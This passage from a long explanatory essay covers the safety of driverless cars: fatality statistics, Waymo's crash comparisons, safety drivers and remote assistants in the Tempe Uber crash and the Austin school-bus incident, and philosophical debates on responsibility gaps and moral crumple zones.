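At 4 million miles a week, which is about Waymo's pace, that takes 62 weeks. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got 275 million miles, because they used a human rate of 1.09. The rate of 1.2 is for 2024. Preliminary figures for 2025 were closer to 1.1, and at that rate the fleet would need about 272 million miles. As human driving gets safer, it takes longer to show that software is better.

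One death lengthens the test considerably:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed at 1.2 per 100 million | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 62 weeks |
| 1 | 395 million | 99 weeks |
| 2 | 525 million | 131 weeks |

A fleet can also be much safer than human drivers and still fail a test that requires 250 million miles without a death. If its true fatality rate is half the human rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing. Even at a tenth of the human rate, it has a 26% chance of failing.

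The calculation is optimistic because it treats every mile as an independent trial, when cars with the same software can fail together. The national rate is also a poor standard for city taxis because it includes country roads and freeways. A fair count also has to include deaths that nobody would blame on the software, such as one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

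### Waymo's safety record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from more than 220 million three months earlier, according to Waymo (2026). It says that this is still too few for a separate comparison of deaths. It compares more common outcomes instead, and on all of them its cars do far better than people:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
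|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than would be expected of human drivers, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Its smallest advantage was in rear-end crashes, where it had 88 with injuries, compared with the 169 expected of human drivers. These figures count all crashes regardless of fault, including those in which someone else ran into a Waymo.

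Waymo compares the crashes it reports to NHTSA with human drivers' crashes in police records from the same counties. It leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the human crash rate in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because human drivers have almost four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo also counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes. An average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles that all vehicles drove would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

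Many people never report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

Luck is not a plausible explanation either. Waymo's cars had about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true average could easily be as high as 9, but that would still be 85% fewer than for human drivers. However, the count of 3 could rise, because Waymo classifies these injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time.

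Critics mostly question the scope of the comparison. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo itself lists several gaps. It cannot adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night, and its cities have little snow. Its comparison also leaves out crashes in which a Waymo touched nothing, because police records do not count such vehicles. If a Waymo swerved and made two other cars collide, the crash could appear in Waymo's reports to NHTSA but not in these figures.

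The results also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether Waymo has made its streets safer. A rider choosing between a Waymo and an Uber would rather know how Waymo compares with sober professionals in fairly new cars, but Waymo says no public data exist for ride-hailing drivers. Insurance claims give a partial answer. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

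The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people on these streets than human drivers would have. But that evidence depends on the company's own crash reports and mileage. Waymo lets anyone download the data behind its figures, including the ID number of each federal crash report, which makes errors easier to find. Another company could publish much less and still meet federal requirements.

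### New software reopens the question

A human driver with 20 safe years behind them will probably drive much the same way tomorrow, but a software update can change how every car in a fleet drives overnight. The fleet's record therefore applies only to the software versions that produced it. Waymo combines all its versions in its figures because separating them would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. It argues that researchers often do this with other safety technology, and that it tests each new version before release.

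Suppose a company releases a major update to its driving software every six weeks, and its cars drive 4 million miles a week. Each version would cover 24 million miles. Even a version no safer than human drivers would have a 75% chance of causing no deaths before it was replaced. The company might never collect enough miles to judge any single version by deaths.

Miles driven by the old version still provide some evidence about the new one if the two drive much alike. Engineers can check this by running both on the same recorded scenes. The check is least reliable for the most dangerous flaws, because it will miss a flaw that appears only in an unusual situation if nobody has recorded a similar one.

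Outcomes that happen more often can be assessed sooner. People have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that a new version does better than they do. The whole fleet drives that far in less than four weeks. If the company first installs the new version in a tenth of the cars to limit the harm from a flaw, collecting the same evidence takes about eight months.

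## Human oversight of driverless cars: safety drivers and remote assistants

Companies usually test new driving software with a *safety driver* at the wheel, who watches the road and takes over if the software errs. Once the car drives with nobody at the wheel, a *remote assistant* in an office can still help when the car requests it. The two roles fail in different ways. A safety driver has to notice danger without a prompt, often within seconds. A remote assistant normally sees nothing until the car sends a request, so the assistant cannot correct a mistake if the software detects no problem.

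### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A safety driver watching software drive has almost nothing to do. Suppose a test car averages 25 mph and needs a person to intervene once every 10,000 miles. Its safety driver waits 400 hours, or ten working weeks, between emergencies. If engineers make the software ten times better, the wait grows to about two working years, and the driver still has only a few seconds to react. People tend to check a reliable machine less carefully than they should, a lapse known as *automation complacency*.

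Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for something similar in factory inspection. They analysed the work of 42 students, who each searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurry except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student uncovered and how long it took. One group worked alone. The other group received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with the defects marked in red.

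The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but it missed 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those 5, and people checking after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suspect that people in the robot group looked at the defects without taking them in. This is a problem for companies that use a camera to check that a safety driver is watching the road, because a driver can face the road and still miss what is on it.

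The evidence for this is modest. The comparison depends on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which looks only for a worse result in the robot group. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, people who packed gift bags with a robot performed as well as they did alone. On the other hand, the circuit-board task took only about 90 minutes, while a safety driver has to stay alert for whole shifts.

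Even an inattentive checker was useful. If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, the students and the robot together found about 94 of the 96 defects, compared with 91 for the robot alone and roughly 77 for a person alone. But on average the students missed 1.7 of the five defects the robot had missed, while people working alone would have missed only 0.8 of them. A factory that used tests of people working alone to predict how many defects would get past both checks would expect fewer than half the actual number.

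### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with driving software that Uber was still developing. Its only occupant was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, reconstructed the crash in detail.

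The software had driven for about 19 minutes when it approached Herzberg at 45 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
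| 5.2 | The software classed her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classed her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software again found an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software classed her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppressed emergency braking for one second |
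| about 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her previous positions. Without that record, it could not determine that she was crossing the road, so it treated her as stationary or, a moment later, as travelling along the next lane.

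Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the safety driver was supposed to take over. But the car gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to reduce the force of the impact.

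Even without the pause, the car would have hit Herzberg under Uber's limits on automatic braking. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared. Braking that hard immediately would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

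The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. At that speed, and with the braking that police calculated was possible on that road, it needed about 22 metres to stop, which left a driver about 2.6 seconds to see Herzberg and brake. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip.

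Uber's instructions made her the main safeguard. Safety drivers had to watch the road and the software, keep their hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake, and report anything unusual through a tablet. Uber had earlier put two people in each car but removed the second after the tablet made the job simpler. The NTSB found that this left more work for the remaining driver and took away a safeguard. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving and did not fully replace them.

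The car had a camera pointing at the driver, so Uber could have discovered that its drivers were using their phones, but it rarely checked the recordings. Uber failed to properly supervise Vasquez, whose job was to supervise the software.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience on her part. Contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the agency blamed on an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing also contributed.

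After the crash, Uber made several changes, all of which had been technically possible before it. The company restored the second person and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. It also made the software keep an object's history when the object's classification changed, allowed hard braking to lessen an unavoidable impact, and left the Volvo's own safety systems on.

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, so only Vasquez was prosecuted. She was charged with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in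 the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her plea agreement reduced the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. The outcome has made Vasquez a common example of a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require companies, before testing on public roads, to submit safety assessments that include their plans for keeping safety drivers attentive. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman notes that the NTSB later rated NHTSA's response unacceptable.

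### Answering a car's questions

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote assistants work. In *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the driverless trucking company's assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), an assistant answers a request from one car and then waits for a request from another, without monitoring any particular car.

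Requests to remote assistants range from checking whether a car is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. Waymo's letter to Markey put the average wait for an answer at "a matter of seconds", during which the car keeps driving itself or stays where it is. The software resolves most requests before anyone replies.

The remote assistant therefore responds to requests from the car through an interface, much like a worker on Mechanical Turk. The software determines when a person gets involved, what the question is and how the answer affects the car. This is weaker oversight than a safety driver's, because a safety driver can brake at any moment for any reason.

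### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms (the hinged signs that tell drivers to wait) extended. The weather was clear. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

A Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which was based on video and written before the agency had determined a cause.

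The five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, broke the same rule, so the assistant was not the only person to make the mistake that morning. But the Waymo had already stopped correctly, and the assistant's answer led it to break the rule.

The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on. "No" could mean that the assistant saw a different kind of vehicle, or that they saw a school bus but thought its lights were off. Two separate questions would have shown which the assistant meant, and would have made them look for the signals specifically. An assistant also needs a way to answer "I can't tell", which should keep the car where it is.

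Investigators also need to know what was on the assistant's screen. A flashing light can look dark in a single frame, and a passing car can hide a stop arm. If the assistant had a poor view, training them to look more carefully would not help much. Transmission delay is a less likely explanation, because Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US offices, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off.

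The assistant may have had a clear view and still made a mistake. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and on how long they take, according to its letter. Measuring response time makes sense when a car is blocking traffic, but it can also encourage an assistant to answer before looking properly. When a car has stopped for a school bus, waiting another ten seconds does little harm.

Waymo says that its cars' software can reject a remote assistant's advice. This safeguard works well when the assistant suggests a path. If the assistant proposes driving around a lorry and a cyclist appears, the car's sensors detect the cyclist and the car waits. In Austin, however, the assistant answered a question of fact. The car had sent the question because its software had not settled it, so the software had no equally simple way to check the answer.

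It could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose the software was 90% sure that it was looking at a school bus with its signals on, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals were on despite a "No" is

`(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%`

An 8% chance of illegally passing a bus full of children is far too high. If a second assistant also answered "No", the probability would fall to about 0.1%, unless the same unclear picture had misled both assistants. These numbers are invented, but they show why even an accurate assistant's answer should not automatically override software that has strong evidence against it.

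Investigators need the remote assistant's answer, the video the assistant saw, the answers available on the screen, the software's confidence level before it requested help, and the rule that allowed the car to drive after a "No". Waymo's engineers wrote that rule, and assistants can't change it during a shift.

### A recall that left the problem open

Waymo had already tried to fix how its cars behave around school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. Waymo identified a software flaw that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. It said it had updated every affected car by 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall formally committed Waymo to correcting the defect, using software it had already installed, but did not take the cars off the road.

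Waymo believed that the update made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had changed the software. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving and leaving. The incident on East Oltorf Street came eight weeks after the date Waymo gave for finishing the update, and the district reported another two days later, involving a bus on a route for students with special needs.

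In November 2026, NHTSA began a new review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations.

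This shows that the update did not end the problem, but the update may still have helped. The school year was only about three months old when the update came, and the period after it may have been much longer. Waymo's fleet has also grown. To compare the two periods, we would need to know how many times its cars met a stopped school bus in each. We would also need the total number of incidents, which, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), is not public.

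St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied it had received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging but incomplete, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. Detection also varies between cities. Koopman points out that Austin's school buses carry cameras that record violations, while Atlanta has depended on people happening to see them. His rough calculation suggests that Waymo's cars had been perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses, the opposite of what Waymo believed about its updated software. Neither Koopman's estimate nor Waymo's is conclusive without a count of encounters with school buses.

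The Austin case also raises the question of whether remote assistants' wrong answers caused any of the later incidents, whose causes NHTSA will review. A driving software update can make a car stop for a bus more reliably, but it does not make an assistant's answer correct. If wrong answers caused several of the later incidents, Waymo would have to change the questions it asks assistants, their training or the weight its software gives to their replies.

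### What the companies told Senator Markey

The frequency of such questions is secret. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). They did disclose other details:

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Can assistants drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
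| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | No |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

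Tesla's assistants may take over as a last resort to move a car out of a bad position, once it has slowed to 2 mph or less. This is remote driving, so the delay matters more. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time, before the person begins to react. Waymo staff have a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February it had used the tool only in training.

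An extra tenth of a second of delay seldom matters when the assistant is giving advice, because the assistant takes far longer than that to look and answer. Still, Markey fairly points out in his report that nobody has established how much delay is safe for remote assistance. Several companies told him that their cars will pull over if the connection fails, which he treats as a sign that the cars depend on assistants. It may also be caution, although a company that wants the public to believe its cars rarely need help could easily publish how often they need it.

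Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad and the only one where many assistants had no US driving licence. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences. Waymo says it trains them in local US road rules and reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, for a team in the United States. In his report, Markey uses the Austin case to ask whether the assistant had a US licence and whether the picture arrived late. That assistant worked in Michigan, so a foreign licence is an unlikely explanation for the mistake, and moving all the jobs to the United States would not have prevented it.

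Waymo argued that the raw number of requests would be a poor measure of its software, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a good reason to publish a better figure rather than none. Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed what the car did, which avoids Waymo's objection, but the company withheld that too, as a trade secret. Motional, a robotaxi company, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026. This shows progress on one kind of problem, but not whether the total number of requests fell.

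Waymo's staffing figures can be used to estimate an upper limit on how many requests its remote assistants handle per trip. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That provides 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of 400,000 weekly trips. If a request takes 20 seconds, assistants could handle an average of at most five per trip, even with no idle time. The real number must be lower, because the 70 include the team that responds to collisions, and assistants need some idle time. The cars clearly do most of the driving themselves, but the figures don't show whether assistants help frequently or very little.

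An average of 43 cars per assistant also doesn't reflect surges in demand. If a power cut darkened traffic lights across a city and 1,000 cars requested help at once, the last car would wait about five minutes, assuming all 70 assistants were free and each answer took 20 seconds. By late 2026, Waymo's fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 cars. With the same number of assistants, each would have 57, though the company may well have hired more.

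At the end of March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. He also promised a bill with rules on where assistants work, how long the delay may be, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. His investigation found no general federal standards for the work, though some narrower rules exist. Zoox wrote in its letter that its assistants' training follows California's regulations, and that a federal exemption for its unusual vehicles allows remote assistance if it meets training and reporting requirements.

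### What an overseer needs

A person can correct a machine only if there is enough time. An alert at the start of Uber's one-second pause would have given Vasquez 1.2 seconds, which is barely enough for someone looking at a phone. A warning when the software began repeatedly changing its classification would have given her about four seconds. But warnings that early would also go off for many harmless objects, and drivers learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. A test car can avoid some of this trade-off by slowing down whenever its software is unsure. The Waymo in Austin had stopped, which gave its remote assistant enough time, and a rule that assistants should take as long as they need for school buses would have preserved that time.

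The overseer also needs the right information. An assistant should see the current view and several seconds of video from before the question, and should be able to look at the bus through another of the car's cameras. It is less clear whether they should see the software's guess. The guess could alert an assistant who has missed a stop arm, but people may search less carefully when a machine has already marked the answer, as Cymek and colleagues found. A sensible compromise would be to ask for the assistant's answer first, then show the software's guess if the two disagree.

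Information is of little use without the authority to act on it. Vasquez could stop the car at any time. The Austin assistant could only answer one question about one bus, and a wrong answer was enough to let the car proceed. The school district could see a pattern across many buses, but could only ask Waymo to stay away. Someone therefore needs the power to suspend the whole fleet's service around schools, under a rule agreed beforehand about how many violations trigger a suspension. Koopman suggests that people outside the company should help make that decision. This seems right for risks to schoolchildren, since a company deciding alone would be weighing its own lost revenue against danger to the children.

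Finally, the work has to be manageable, which it may not be if a safety driver has too little to do or a remote assistant has too much. May Mobility gives its assistants ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, with breaks, three or four days in a row. The companies chose these schedules themselves, and none of their letters included evidence of how accuracy changes over a shift.

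A robotaxi company could measure how often its remote assistants make mistakes by mixing recorded clips of school buses into the requests they receive. Airport security scanners similarly test whether screeners are paying attention by sometimes inserting a false image of a weapon into a picture of a bag. If assistants got 10 out of 1,000 clips wrong, the company would know their error rate was about 1% and could decide whether one person's answer should be enough to send a car past a bus. Regular tests would also give assistants a reason to stay alert, because they would keep encountering cases where a careless answer is wrong.

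## Blame when a machine takes a person's place

When a careless driver injures someone, the victim knows whom to blame. If driving software makes the same mistake, an investigator may find that its engineers worked carefully and could not have predicted it. The company can still owe the victim an explanation and compensation, but some philosophers argue that nobody deserves blame, a situation they call a *responsibility gap*.

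### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has that much control and foresight over a particular act of a machine that learns.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for the harm.

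Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its name. The owner of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and so takes on responsibility for using it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer remains responsible. Machines that learn upset this division. One of his examples is an office lift that adapts to a building's traffic by trial and error, and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Engineers also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by making them.

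Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thought blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss, but Sparrow considered it unfair to blame the commanding officer if the weapon really chooses its own targets. Nobody can punish the machine itself unless it can suffer. A machine that could suffer as people do would deserve the same concern as a human soldier, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

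Neither argument fits today's robotaxis very well. Matthias's lift keeps learning after installation, whereas Waymo tests each version of its software before release. Sparrow accepted that commanders are responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He saw a responsibility gap only when a machine acts for its own reasons, and a car that brakes too late has not decided to hurt anyone.

### The same mistake by a person and by software

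Suppose a car turning left at dusk pulls out in front of a motorcycle because the car's driver underestimates the motorcycle's speed, and the motorcyclist breaks a leg. Suppose this happens twice, once with a person driving the car and once with software.

The first premise is reasonable in both cases, provided it doesn't demand too much foresight. A person who glances once and turns can foresee that this is dangerous, which is enough to blame them even if they cannot foresee hitting this particular motorcycle. By the same standard, an engineer only has to foresee that the software is likely to misjudge motorcycles at dusk, not that this crash will happen.

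This weakens the second premise. Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a given lift will. But nobody expects such a guarantee from a human driver. Suppose tests show that the software makes this mistake once in 10 million turns, and the fleet makes 50 million turns a year. The company can expect five such crashes a year, though it cannot predict where. If a month's work would have prevented most of them and the company released the software anyway, somebody made a blameworthy decision. Perhaps nobody is to blame if no reasonable test would have revealed the flaw.

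A human driver can also be blameless, for example if the motorcycle's headlight was off. People accepted that some crashes are nobody's fault long before software could drive. But a good driver who normally looks twice may look only once on the evening of the crash, and deserves blame for that lapse. Software doesn't have lapses of this kind, so if its makers took every reasonable care, the motorcyclist has the same broken leg but no one to blame. A responsibility gap seems most real in this case, but it exists only because nobody was careless, so it is not a good reason to prefer the human driver.

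The third premise is plausible for any car now on the road. Software can cause a crash, but there is no good evidence that a driving system understands that it has done wrong or suffers when engineers switch it off.

### Tracing blame to people and companies

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to facts about its surroundings, so a car should slow down for a motorcycle. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs or operates the system must understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

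A company can easily fail the tracing condition. An engineer may know that the software misjudges motorcycles but have no say over its release, while the executive who approves the release has never heard of the problem. The company could prevent this by making a named executive review the known weaknesses and sign for them. Tracing therefore works better as a rule for organising a company than as proof that someone always deserves blame. But senior managers who never appoint such an executive may deserve blame for that.

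*The Start Button Problem* (2025) offers a shorter reply to Sparrow, which is that the commander had control because they chose whether to activate the weapon. The commander did control the decision to take the risk. Matthias considered that decision separate from what the machine then did, and allowed that a manufacturer might be at fault for not warning buyers about its lifts. But once we agree that an executive is responsible for releasing the car, the dispute narrows to whether someone must also deserve blame for this particular left turn.

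The company itself can also be to blame. According to Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), an organisation can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally important choice, can judge the options and can control which one it takes. A robotaxi company can study its near misses with motorcycles, stop its cars from making left turns at dusk, and change the software in every car. It can deserve blame for doing none of this, even if each employee did only a little wrong.

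Other philosophers deny that the gap exists. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that these harms are either blameless or the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think the real question is whether the machine is safe enough. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. Peter Königs (2022) asks believers in the gap to explain exactly when it occurs and why it would matter.

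These critics seem right about today's robotaxis. The software's left turn was either the result of a careless decision or an accident that careful people failed to prevent, and neither is new. The difficulty of finding out which it was may be new, because hundreds of people worked on the software and the company holds the records. Better records can reduce this failure of answerability.

### Wanting someone punished

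Even if nobody deserves blame, the injured motorcyclist may want someone punished. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people naturally look for a culprit when they suffer harm. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm, but often neither they nor their makers will deserve punishment. This mismatch between people's desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it is the *retribution gap*.

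Danaher thinks the law can arrange compensation fairly easily, but he doesn't think money from a company will satisfy the desire to see someone punished. After the financial crisis of 2008, many people wanted individual bankers punished, not just banks fined. He accepts that someone who believes strictly in deserved punishment should see no injustice here, because nobody guilty goes free. But he worries that people may punish a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. He also sees an opportunity for those who want criminal justice to focus on preventing harm.

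One proposed remedy is to hold a company's senior managers responsible for its robots, as armies hold officers responsible for their troops. Managers might take more care if they knew this in advance. Danaher warns that such a rule can be too strict. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

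Some evidence supports the psychological part of the argument. In Eng and Yam's experiments, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, people were willing to punish machines for wrongdoing but felt less satisfied that justice had been done than when they punished people. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) mention that after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars that had nothing to do with it. The attacks could have been misdirected revenge, but the attackers may simply have resented companies testing cars on their streets.

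The desire to punish may also be weaker when no person is involved. An expert interviewed for *‘That’s just weird’*, a study of professional opinion on automated vehicles, suggested that a victim's family might accept a death more easily if there was no "face to blame". This is only one person's guess, but it is a reason not to assume everyone will react as Danaher expects.

### Blaming the nearest person

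In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, but the person who absorbs the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Operators thought too much water was flowing through the system and shut off pumps needed to cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. News coverage focused on the operators' errors.

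Elish found a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of an Air France flight from Brazil, which fell into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two younger pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, responded wrongly, and the plane hit the water less than five minutes later. American news reports stressed the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

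The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, so Elish's point is about how much of the blame they received. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine whose software gave several patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer after investigators had spent months finding the cause, and the technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, around a person who appears to have been in control.

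Chinese news reports fit this pattern but do not prove it. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found that reporters named distracted driving as a factor in 28.7% of crashes involving partly automated cars, against 9.8% of crashes involving other vehicles. Reporters may be too quick to blame the driver of a partly automated car, but drivers may also pay less attention when the car does some of the driving.

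A responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame, and a moral crumple zone concerns who gets it, so both can occur in the same case. Timing also affects who gets blamed. A few days after the Tempe crash, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, while television stations repeatedly showed the safety driver looking down. The driver deserved some of the blame, but the detailed account of Uber's failures came much later.

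Now suppose that a safety driver had been watching the road properly, but the software did not reveal the danger until a fifth of a second before impact. On the first day, the public blames the driver because they were at the wheel of a car that killed someone. A year later, when the driver may already have lost their job, investigators show that nobody could have reacted in time. If they also find that the engineers took reasonable care, the public has no one left to blame, which creates the retribution gap.

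When nobody is in the driver's seat, the public may reach that second stage immediately, unless it finds another person to blame. The remote assistant who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin would be an obvious choice.

### Experiments on blame

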